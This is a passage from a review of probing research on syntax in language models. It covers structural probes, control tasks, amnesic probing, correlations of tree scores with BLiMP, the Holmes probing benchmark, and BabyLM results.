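To get a tree from the distances, one takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One can find it by repeatedly linking the closest remaining pair, skipping any link that would close a loop. Here this selects the three pairs at a distance of 1, which form the correct tree despite the error in the last row. The usual score is the share of true links recovered, here 3 out of 3. Linking each word to the next would score 2 out of 3, because it links "The" to "old".

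A third number for each word would remove the remaining error. If "stopped" moved to (0, 0, 1) and the other words had a zero in third place, every squared distance would match the tree. Ordinary distances could never match it, because "The", "old" and "stopped" would each have to be 1 away from "car" and 2 away from one another. Each pair would then have to lie on opposite sides of "car", which is impossible for three points. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

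These were their results on newspaper sentences:

| Source of the distances | True links recovered |
|---|---|
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5% |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| ELMo, first layer that adds context | 77.0% |
| The same ELMo word vectors with an untrained layer on top | 59.8% |
| No vectors, each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |

The probe can't build good trees from just any vectors. Trained ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs, scored 17 points higher than a layer of the same design with random weights. The trees also take up a small part of the hidden states. Scores stopped improving once **B** produced 64 to 128 numbers per word, although BERT large's hidden states have 1,024.

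Such trees could explain how a model handles agreement. In "The car behind those trees is yellow", "car" is closer to the verb in the syntax tree than "trees" is. In a blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt showed a few examples in which the subject and verb stayed close in BERT large as more plural nouns came between them. The distances looked much the same when the verb had the wrong form, so BERT was probably not just matching words of the same number. Hewitt left a full study of agreement to later work, and warned that researchers can use a probe to answer only a "proxy question", whether the model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract, and not whether the model has learned it.

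### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe trains on correct answers, so it may learn the task instead of finding information already in the hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk with a control task that has no linguistic content. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word a random tag and used the same tag in every sentence, so "car" might always count as a verb and "stopped" as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

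They tested several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Which word each word depends on | Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Which word each word depends on | Small neural network | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

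The neural network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech, and far better at memorising random labels. On the dependency task, it was clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe, which compares two hidden states using a single matrix. This might mean that some syntactic information is not available to a simpler probe. But the network did even better on the random version of the task, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Making the network much smaller raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

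Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), in line with earlier research, but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its tag. The same concern applies to the order of layers that Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT, which also relied on classifier performance.

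*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks as too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is unclear how to design a control task for a property of a whole sentence. Researchers also disagree about whether probes should be simple. Some argue that only the most powerful probe gives a good estimate of how much information the hidden states contain. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure the amount of information, but most people who use probes want to know how easily a model could access it.

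Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease directly. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Alice encodes the labels with a probe, and each label costs as many bits as its surprisal. Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so the total must include the cost of the probe. One way to include it is to send the labels in blocks:

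1. Alice sends a small first block without using a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next, larger block, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has everything.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples makes expensive mistakes in the early blocks, so its total is high even if its final accuracy is excellent.

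Voita and Titov used a neural network that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. On ELMo's first contextual layer, its accuracy was 97.5% on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on random tags. The description lengths differed much more, at 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Treating all tags as equally likely would take about 5,100 kilobits. With ELMo's context-free word vectors, the network was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real tags had the shorter description, at 173 kilobits compared with 302.

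Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes in that study could have relied on a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning, so the control probes were trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position.

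### Information that is present but not used

Even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show whether the language model uses the property the probe detects. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's output to the model's predictions. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied. The property couldn't help those models with their task, but probes could still learn to predict it. But Belinkov also cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it was easier to extract.

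One way to find out whether a model uses some information is to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT base. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier could do noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they passed the remaining vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. With nothing deleted, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, so this is an easy task.)

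| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions deleted (of 768) | Words correct afterwards | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
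| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The evidence that BERT uses a property is clearest for part of speech, where removing the relevant directions hurt its predictions far more than removing random ones. The top row is much weaker evidence, because deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing to predict words from. Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that is present but apparently unused. A probe could find them easily, yet removing them didn't hurt BERT's predictions at all.

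This result applies only to the last step of the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. The boundaries also mattered slightly for BERT's training task, filling in masked words. Removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random deletion lowered it only to 57.3%.

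Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal (0.085). Six data points are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general. The removal method is also imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) retested it on three properties, and for two of them random deletion did more damage than targeted removal. This didn't happen with two newer methods, which remove less unrelated information.

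### Tree scores and grammatical errors in 32 models

If syntax trees in the hidden states help models with grammar, a model with more accurate trees should do better on minimal pairs. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. The models included decoders such as Llama 3.1 8B, encoders such as RoBERTa, and four sizes of the encoder-decoder T5. Manning, who co-developed the structural probe, was part of the team.

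Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes for each model on newspaper sentences. The first was the structural probe. The second was a variant that rotates the hidden states and rescales each number instead of using an arbitrary matrix. The third, the head-word probe, predicts which word each word depends on, so it also recovers the direction of the links. They then ran all three probes on the acceptable sentences in BLiMP.

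Tree scores could correlate with BLiMP scores just because some models have better hidden states in every respect. To check this, the team added a control probe unrelated to syntax, which takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts how far apart they are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. If this probe predicted BLiMP scores as well as the syntax probes did, the correlation would not show that syntax trees in particular matter.

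The main analysis fits a straight line through the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × tree score + error

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural probe | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word probe | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP scores that the line accounts for. Adjusted R² subtracts the share expected by chance, so it can fall below zero. A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose tree score is 10 points higher would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. This weak relationship isn't statistically significant, and tree scores account for at most about 5% of the variation.

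BLiMP's categories gave one apparent exception. For reflexive pronouns, as in "Many girls insulted themselves", the structural probe predicted scores with an adjusted R² of 0.27 (p = 0.019 after correcting for the number of categories), and the rotating variant reached 0.36. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because the control probe, which had learned nothing about syntax, also predicted scores on irregular word forms, with an adjusted R² of 0.30. With this many comparisons, a few unrelated pairs of scores may correlate by chance. The head-word probe didn't show the relationship with reflexives.

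The slopes for subject-verb agreement were slightly negative for all three probes, even though agreement ought to be the best case for trees. The team looked more closely at two difficult sets of agreement sentences and two sets of questions. In the agreement sentence "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", a model that represents the link between "prints" and "aggravate" has what it needs to choose the right verb form. The questions have a similar crucial link. For each sentence, the team recorded whether the structural probe found the link and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time in most models.

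A match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model is right on 70%, the two outcomes would match 54% of the time even if they were unrelated (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). If both rates were 90%, they would match 82% of the time. At least on sets of medium difficulty, the observed match rates are about what one would expect if the probe's success had little to do with the model's.

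### What the comparison leaves open

Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that tree scores do "not at all" predict performance on minimal pairs is stronger than their data can support. The structural probe's adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the true relationship could be absent or moderately strong. Many of the models also come from the same families, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

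The models' BLiMP scores may also be too similar to show a relationship. Agarwal and colleagues describe the scores as high across the models, and say of the head-word probe that there isn't enough spread for anything to predict. Similarly, height and weight would seem nearly unrelated in a group of people who all weighed about the same. A broader range of models, including some trained on little text, might show a clearer relationship. But that relationship might arise because training improves everything at once, which is the problem the control probe was meant to address.

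The team's sentence-level comparison avoids this difficulty by testing, within each model, whether tree scores were higher on the sentences the model got right than on those it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets showed a significant difference in that direction for at least five of the 32 models. This makes it harder to attribute the negative result to similarity between the models, although sentences from one template have similar trees, which leaves little room for a difference in scores.

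BLiMP might be part of the reason. A model that follows the first-noun rule that Kodner and colleagues described can do well on subject-verb agreement even if its hidden states encode syntax trees poorly, and encoding them better would not help.

The result supports two interpretations. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probes fail to reveal what a model knows about syntax and that behavioural tests remain the "gold standard". In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) conclude instead that the two methods recover different aspects of syntactic knowledge. The second interpretation fits better with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose grammaticality probes separated BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. Hidden states evidently contain information relevant to BLiMP that a tree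 score doesn't measure. On either interpretation, a tree score is not a sound basis for predicting how often a model will make grammatical errors.

### Changing the network to test for use

Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter any hidden states, so they couldn't test whether a model relies on its trees. Other researchers have intervened on syntactic information. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), for example, altered information about relative clauses instead of deleting it, and measured the effect on the model's choice of verb form.

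Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied single units, the individual numbers in a model's hidden states. In seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to the acceptable and unacceptable sentences in each BLiMP set. The selection was stable when they repeated it on two halves of a set, with an overlap of 63% to 95% depending on the set.

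They then set those units to zero and tested each model on sentences they had not used to select the units. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would have been 3.9 points. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how consistently a set's units could be identified and how much accuracy fell when they were zeroed. Elazar and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in BERT.

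BLiMP tests three kinds of agreement, which involve verbs, reflexive pronouns and determiners. The units selected for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, but they overlapped by only 6% to 8% with units selected for the rest of BLiMP. In Gemma, English and Russian agreement shared about 10% of units, and English and Chinese agreement about 2%. Models may therefore have a partly general mechanism for agreement, which could not be detected from any behavioural score.

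Some of the overlap might have little to do with grammar. When the researchers replaced a noun or verb with a word that changed the meaning but not the grammar, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the lower end of the range for agreement. They also switched off the units for one grammatical phenomenon at a time, not the shared units as a group. This showed that the selected units matter in most of the models, but not that different kinds of agreement depend on the shared ones. The researchers describe their analyses as "primarily correlational".

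### A probe for a rival theory of syntax

Dependency trees are only one account of syntax, and Chen and Chin looked for structure that these trees leave out. They compared questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, the second subject ("him" or "he") is one link away from the second verb in the dependency tree. A structural probe that recovered only this tree would therefore give the same distance between them each time. In all 13 models tested, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters, most layers gave a larger distance in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and a smaller one in the "think" question. The differences were modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3 on distances of 2 to 3.

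Chen and Chin explain this with phases, from Chomsky's Minimalist Program. In this theory, the grammar builds a sentence in stages and closes off most of each completed part, or phase, to later operations. "He ate" is a finite clause, with a tensed verb, and forms a phase containing both words. "Him to eat" lacks that outer phase and has a smaller phase boundary between the subject and the verb. The theory makes no predictions about vectors, so Chen and Chin add the assumption that words within a completed phase have more similar hidden states. "He ate" also has the smaller boundary, so they have to assume that sharing the larger phase outweighs it.

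The difference could have simpler explanations. "To" separates the two words in the second question, and only the third has a verb that agrees with its subject. The choice of "expect" or "think" could also matter, but the difference remained when both questions used "expect" ("What did she expect he ate?"). To test the other explanations, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from a different sentence. They ran the model on "What did she expect him to eat?" but replaced the hidden state of "expect" with that of a verb like "think". The words in the sentence stayed the same, so any change in the distance between "him" and "eat" had to come from the substituted hidden state.

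The theory predicts that this substitution will bring "him" and "eat" closer together and move "what" and "him" further apart, and that the reverse substitution will do the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models, and at least one direction of substitution worked as predicted in 11. Chen and Chin have no explanation for why the other models differ. The opposite movements are hard to explain by sentence length or general complexity, but they aren't evidence for phases in particular, because another theory that treats finite clauses as tighter units could make the same prediction.

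This intervention tests less than switching off units does. Kryvosheieva and colleagues switched off units and measured whether a model still preferred the acceptable sentence. Chen and Chin used the probe to measure whether one change to the hidden states led to another, so their result leaves open whether this structure affects the model's choice of words.

### When a tree would explain a prediction

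Suppose a structural probe recovers the link between "car" and "is" from a model's hidden states for "The car behind those trees is yellow". If the probe can't recover that link from an untrained network, training probably put it there. This doesn't yet explain why the model gives a higher probability to "is" than to "are", because the model could be matching the verb to the first noun without using the syntax tree.

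Testing whether the tree explains the model's behaviour would require an experiment that changes the tree and little else. For example, a researcher could alter a decoder's hidden states before it predicts the verb, so that the probe identifies "trees" as the subject. If "are" then became more likely than "is", and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the tree would help to explain the model's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy that came close to this. Changing the information a probe had identified could alter a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects weren't consistent across models or probes. A tree may therefore explain one model's behaviour and not another's, even if both have the same probe score.

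Representational probes are also a poor way to find the weaknesses that Li hopes to identify, because no probe score, high or low, is enough to predict which verb a model will choose. Researchers have to test a model's output to learn whether it makes agreement errors, and can then use probes and interventions to investigate the cause.

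## Holmes: when probing produces a ranking

Most probing studies cover a few models or one area of grammar. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) applied the same kind of probe to 59 models on 208 datasets and ranked the models by the results. Holmes is both a set of probes and a leaderboard, so it shows whether the two purposes Li distinguishes can be combined.

### Gaps in 274 studies

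Waldis and colleagues first searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 for the words "probe" and "probing". After checking the matches by hand and adding some influential earlier work, they had 274 studies of linguistic phenomena in language models. About three quarters trained classifiers on hidden states, and a fifth had models fill in blanks. The search would have missed many behavioural studies that use neither word.

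The studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but only a small share of the possible combinations. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, RoBERTa on 42%, and only one other model on more than 20%. Part-of-speech tagging was the only task they had tried on more than 20% of the models. Llama 2 and models trained to follow instructions were almost absent. Anyone comparing two models would usually have found results on different tasks.

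### From a sentence to a place in the ranking

Holmes covers 66 phenomena in English, grouped into five types. Waldis and colleagues illustrate all five with the sentence "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air":

| Type | Datasets | What the probe predicts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Is the verb form right? | Yes ("were" would be wrong) |
| Syntax | 75 | Part of speech of "cucumber" | Singular noun |
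| Semantics | 67 | Role of "into the air" | Direction |
| Reasoning | 19 | Does the sentence contain a negation? | No |
| Discourse | 28 | Role of the passage in the text's structure | Satellite (supports a more central passage) |

BLiMP supplied 67 of the datasets, and Zorro, a similar set that uses words children hear, supplied 21. Holmes doesn't compare the two sentences of a pair. The probe has to accept or reject each one separately. For a BLiMP set with sentences like "A sketch of lights does not / do not appear", the procedure is as follows:

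1. Separate the 1,000 pairs into 2,000 sentences, labelled acceptable or unacceptable.
2. Run each sentence through the language model and average the hidden states of its last layer, which gives one vector per sentence.
3. Train a linear probe on 70% of the sentences, use 10% to choose the best version of it, and test it on the remaining 20%.
4. Calculate an F1 score for each label and average the two.
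5. Repeat with five random seeds and take the mean.

The F1 score combines precision (how many of the sentences given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of those that deserve it get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the test set has 200 acceptable and 200 unacceptable sentences, and the probe labels 160 of the former and 60 of the latter "acceptable". For "acceptable", precision is 160/220 and recall is 160/200, so F1 is 0.76. For "unacceptable", precision is 140/180 and recall is 140/200, so F1 is 0.74. The model's score on this dataset is their mean, 0.75.

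The ranking uses each model's mean winning rate instead of these scores. If 0.75 beats the scores of 40 of the 58 other models, the model's winning rate on this dataset is 69%. Its place in the ranking depends on the average of its winning rates over all datasets. Winning rates can combine very different tests, but they ignore how large the differences between scores are. They also depend on which models are included. Sixteen of the 59 are versions of Pythia, so a model that beat all of those and nothing else would have a winning rate of 28%.

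Waldis and colleagues checked the probes with control tasks, which replace the labels with random ones. Scores were on average 0.31 higher with the real labels. To save computation, they ran this check only on models with at most 200 million parameters. The check matters more for larger models, because their vectors are usually longer, which gives a linear probe more weights and so more room to memorise labels.

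### Results by type, size and training

FLAN-UL2, an encoder-decoder with 20 billion parameters, ranked first overall, but different models led on different types of phenomena. Probes generally scored higher on morphology and syntax than on semantics, reasoning and discourse. *Give it Space!* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) reports a similar pattern in small encoders. The encoders scored 0.71 to 0.75 on syntax and 0.58 to 0.63 on morphology, but only 0.46 to 0.48 on reasoning, 0.43 to 0.46 on semantics and 0.32 to 0.35 on discourse.

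The tests are not equally hard, so these figures don't establish that models know more about grammar than about meaning. All the morphology datasets have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 0.5, but some of the discourse datasets have many. Waldis and colleagues report that scores were typically 0.6 to 0.9 on tests with two answers and around 0.3 on those with many. The result for reasoning is more convincing, since most of those datasets also have two answers and the small encoders still did little better than guessing.

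Larger models ranked higher. The winning rate rose from about 20% to 60% across the Pythia models and from about 40% to 70% across the T5 models. Morphology and syntax improved abruptly at around half a billion parameters in Pythia and one billion in T5, then slowly, while the other types improved more steadily.

Waldis and colleagues also compared 11 models trained to follow instructions with the models they came from. These are some of the changes in winning rate:

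| Original and tuned model | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Reasoning | Discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Chat | −8% | +5% | −6% | −8% | −2% |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | +9% | +6% | 0% | +7% | +1% |
| Llama 2 13B, Tülu 2 | +6% | +3% | −13% | +1% | −13% |
| Llama 2 70B, Chat | +24% | +13% | +3% | +3% | +13% |
| UL2, FLAN-UL2 | +41% | +15% | +6% | +11% | −1% |
| Reported average of all 11 | +10% | +5% | −3% | +4% | −1% |

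Holmes concludes that instruction tuning makes models better at mimicking language than at understanding it. The table only weakly supports this. Reasoning, which the paper counts as understanding, improved on average, and the 11 published changes for discourse average slightly above zero. The two versions of Llama 2 13B also show that the effect depends heavily on how developers tune the model.

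### Whether decoders really represent words less well

Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders had a mean winning rate of 52% and decoders 21%. To find out why, Waldis and colleagues examined the 20 most common words in the part-of-speech data. The probe tagged words such as "the" more accurately and consistently from the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa (110 million parameters) than from those of GPT-2. Larger decoders did better than GPT-2, but even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters didn't match the two encoders.

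Waldis and colleagues attribute this to the missing right-hand context, which may make a decoder's hidden state for "the" vary a lot with the word's position. But "the" is an article whatever follows, so it should be easy to tag without that context. Right-hand context does matter for a word like "old", which describes a noun in "The old car stopped" but acts as one in "The old need care".

The choice of layer is at least as likely an explanation. An encoder's last layer is used to predict the word at the same position, while a decoder's is used to predict the next word. Probing the last layer at "the" therefore tests an encoder on the word it is about to output, but a decoder on the word it has just read. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT could recover about 94% of visible words from its last layer, which shows how much this helps an encoder.

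Lequeu and colleagues found direct evidence that predicting words can remove other information from the last layer. In a six-layer encoder, a linear probe recovered a word's position in the document well from the fifth layer (R² of 0.82) but poorly from the sixth (0.34 at most). They then built a model that stores positions in a separate part of each hidden state. That part lost the position information in the last layer only when the model also had to use that part to predict words. The experiment tested positions in encoders, not parts of speech in decoders, but it shows that information missing from the last layer may be present one layer earlier.

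Averaging over the sentence also puts decoders at a disadvantage. In a decoder, the hidden states for "These casseroles" are identical in "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" because the error comes later, so half of the averaged vectors contain no information about it. In an encoder, all four can differ. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using the final token and the best layer. When they trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on ordinary sentences and randomly damaged copies, accuracy was 99% for all six decoders. Random damage is easier to detect than most of BLiMP's errors, but decoders clearly encode a general difference between good and bad sentences.

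Some of the encoders' advantage may still be real. In the BabyLM Challenge, Bazin and colleagues found that models trained to fill in masked words also did better on BLiMP when measured by probabilities. GPT-2 scored 75% after training on 100 million words, while ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT, scored 80% after only 10 million. This comparison isn't clean either, because GPT-2 was a baseline and ELC-BERT won the competition. The 70-billion-parameter decoder's result is best understood as a result about its last layer.

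Using only the last layer keeps the method the same for every model, which is necessary for a ranking, but Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that it is a limitation. To explain what a particular model encodes, researchers may need to choose the layer and the token to suit that model.

### Comparison with other leaderboards

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models with openly available parameters by their answers to prompted questions, including school mathematics and general knowledge. Waldis and colleagues compared its ranking with theirs using Kendall's tau:

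τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For syntax, semantics and discourse, τ was between 0.55 and 0.58, so the two leaderboards put about 78% of pairs of models in the same order. It was 0.65 for morphology and 0.78 for reasoning, where the leaderboards agreed on 89% of pairs. The ordinary leaderboard therefore predicted much of the Holmes ranking. Model size probably explains part of the agreement, because larger models tend to do better on both, and the comparison doesn't correct for size.

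The comparison with HELM, a broad set of evaluations from Stanford, gave a very different result. Waldis and colleagues used HELM's code to ask 40 decoders which sentence of each pair was correct, on 22 of BLiMP's sets. This ranking was almost unrelated to the one from probing the same sets (τ = 0.05). They conclude that prompting can't replace probing, but most of the prompted scores were below chance. A ranking of models that can't do a task is mostly noise and wouldn't agree with any other ranking, however good. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the probes measured grammar well. A comparison with sentence probabilities, which HELM had used for BLiMP, would have been more informative. Newer models such as Gemma 4 answer such questions much better.

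Holmes also can't rank commercial models whose hidden states are not public, although these are among the most widely used. The newest models in the 2024 study, such as Mixtral, are now about three years old.

### One benchmark, two uses

Ranking a model with 70 billion parameters on Holmes takes about eight days of computing. To reduce this, Waldis and colleagues created FlashHolmes, which leaves out 18 datasets with restrictive licences and uses one in 32 of the training examples. It needs about 3% of the computation and usually places a model within one or two ranks of its position on Holmes.

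In 2026, researchers used FlashHolmes both to analyse existing models and to promote a new one. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, 2026) used it to study what models lose when compressed to save memory. They report that compression lowered scores on discourse, syntax and morphology, but often left the hidden states just as good at predicting people's brain activity. Li has this kind of analysis in mind, but some of the published figures look like copying errors. Seven scores for a compressed model with 3 billion parameters match those of a different compressed model half its size to three decimal places.

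Lequeu and colleagues used FlashHolmes to argue for their new encoder, which scored best on 42 of 65 phenomena. Its GLUE average was 0.78, slightly below two of the three standard designs they compared it with, so the probes showed a difference that the GLUE average didn't. Lequeu and colleagues attribute the gains to the information about position that the new encoder preserves. But they designed it so that predicting words wouldn't erase this information, and FlashHolmes probes the last layer, where other encoders lose it. The standard encoders might have done as well if probed one layer earlier.

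*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes a different approach to linguistic testing. Some benchmarks now require models to analyse sentences as a linguist would, or to explain grammar as a teacher would. These benchmarks can include commercial models, but a model may answer wrongly because it can't explain the grammar, even if it knows it.

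### CoLA and BLiMP in competitions

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) became part of a leaderboard much earlier, as one of GLUE's nine tasks. Teams trained their systems on about 8,500 of its sentences, then had them judge whether new ones were acceptable. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a system that always answered "acceptable" would be right about 70% of the time. GLUE therefore scored the task with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for such a system and 1 for a perfect one.

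GLUE included CoLA, a set of sentences written by linguists, but this gave developers only a small reason to care about grammar. A gain of nine points on CoLA raised the GLUE average by one. The single score also didn't show which constructions a system misclassified, or how much grammar its language model had learned before fine-tuning.

BLiMP kept more of its value as a probe in the BabyLM Challenge because it needs no fine-tuning and reports a score for each phenomenon. The challenge, which began in 2023, limits training text to 10 or 100 million words. Its organisers want to make training more efficient and to learn how children acquire language, but these aims can conflict when teams compete for scores. Bazin and colleagues point out that the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, trained on equal parts of the official corpus, educational web pages and synthetic text. Only about 10% of its training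 text was child-directed speech, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used none.

A model could also score high on BLiMP without having learned grammar in the way the organisers hoped. ELC-BERT won both tracks in 2023, but the version trained on 10 million words preferred surface rules on a test called MSGS, as did most other entries. MSGS measures which of two rules a model adopts when both fit its training examples. A surface rule might depend on whether "the" comes before "a", and a grammatical rule on the form of the main verb. BLiMP measures only which sentences a model prefers, and different rules can lead to the same preference.

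### Training a model for the test

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, deliberately made BLiMP a target. They trained a small GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text and chose the nine BLiMP sets on which it did worst, all below chance. For each set, they trained a new model in which synthetic text replaced 1% of the data. The text read like ordinary writing but included about 3,000 sentences with the construction in question. Another model had 1% synthetic text without a particular target. These are four of the nine results, with simplified examples:

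| Example (acceptable / unacceptable) | Web text only | Untargeted synthetic text | Targeted synthetic text | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only boys who Ann likes ever smile / Boys who only Ann likes ever smile | 21% | 17% | 69% | 64% |
| It's herself that Ann likes / It's herself that likes Ann | 37% | 45% | 79% | 50% |
| Each boy is there smiling / There is each boy smiling | 23% | 13% | 52% | 58% |
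| The boys who like Ann hurt themselves / herself | 49% | 50% | 46% | not reported |

Training on targeted text raised scores on eight of the nine sets and generally didn't lower the overall BLiMP score. For sentences like "It's herself that Ann likes", about 30 examples were enough to raise the score to 72%. The architecture can evidently learn to prefer the right sentences in these cases, so a lack of examples is a good explanation for most of the original failures. BLiMP helped produce this explanation because the researchers trained models to do well on it and knew exactly what they had changed.

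The comparison with Llama 3 is less meaningful because Renduchintala and Bhatia wrote training text to match the structure of the test, and nobody had done that for Llama 3. Their model has 124 million parameters and beat one with 70 billion, so they suggest that the content of training data may matter more than its quantity. Their model may have learned the general rule for reflexives or only this sentence pattern. Its scores improved on some related sets, which suggests that it learned more than the pattern, but got worse on others.

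A probe can therefore still describe a model that developers have trained to do well on it, but success on the test sentences is then weaker evidence that the model has learned the rule behind them. Waldis and colleagues argue that Holmes remains valid even if a model has trained on its datasets, because instruction tuning doesn't directly train the model's hidden states, only its answers. But a model computes its answers from its hidden states, so training on the labels could well make those labels easier for a probe to find.

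The remedy is to test the same rule with sentences that developers didn't have in mind. McCoy and colleagues did this by testing BERT on HANS templates that they had left out of its retraining. The BabyLM organisers also try to limit training for the test. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), they announced one task in the official 2026 evaluation only shortly before the deadline. That task comes from Global PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, so it can't show whether a high BLiMP score reflects grammar that carries over to new sentences.

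## What 337 studies show together about syntactic weaknesses

Holmes ran one kind of test on many models. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a 2026 systematic review by Nora Graichen, Iria de-Dios-Flores and Gemma Boleda, instead combines the published results of 337 studies of syntax. It is the largest test so far of Li's claim that probing gives a global view of models' weaknesses. The combined results show that models handle agreement well and many other parts of grammar less well. But most of the evidence comes from old models tested in English, and outsiders can't run many of the same tests on today's leading commercial models.

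### Building the database

Graichen and colleagues searched Google Scholar for combinations of terms such as "syntactic knowledge" and "transformer". They also went through the 263 works cited in six earlier reviews and most of the articles that cited those reviews. With a cut-off date of 31 July 2025, they found 636 papers. They excluded studies of older designs such as LSTMs, studies of encoder-decoder models such as T5, papers with no experiments on syntax, and all theses and blog posts.

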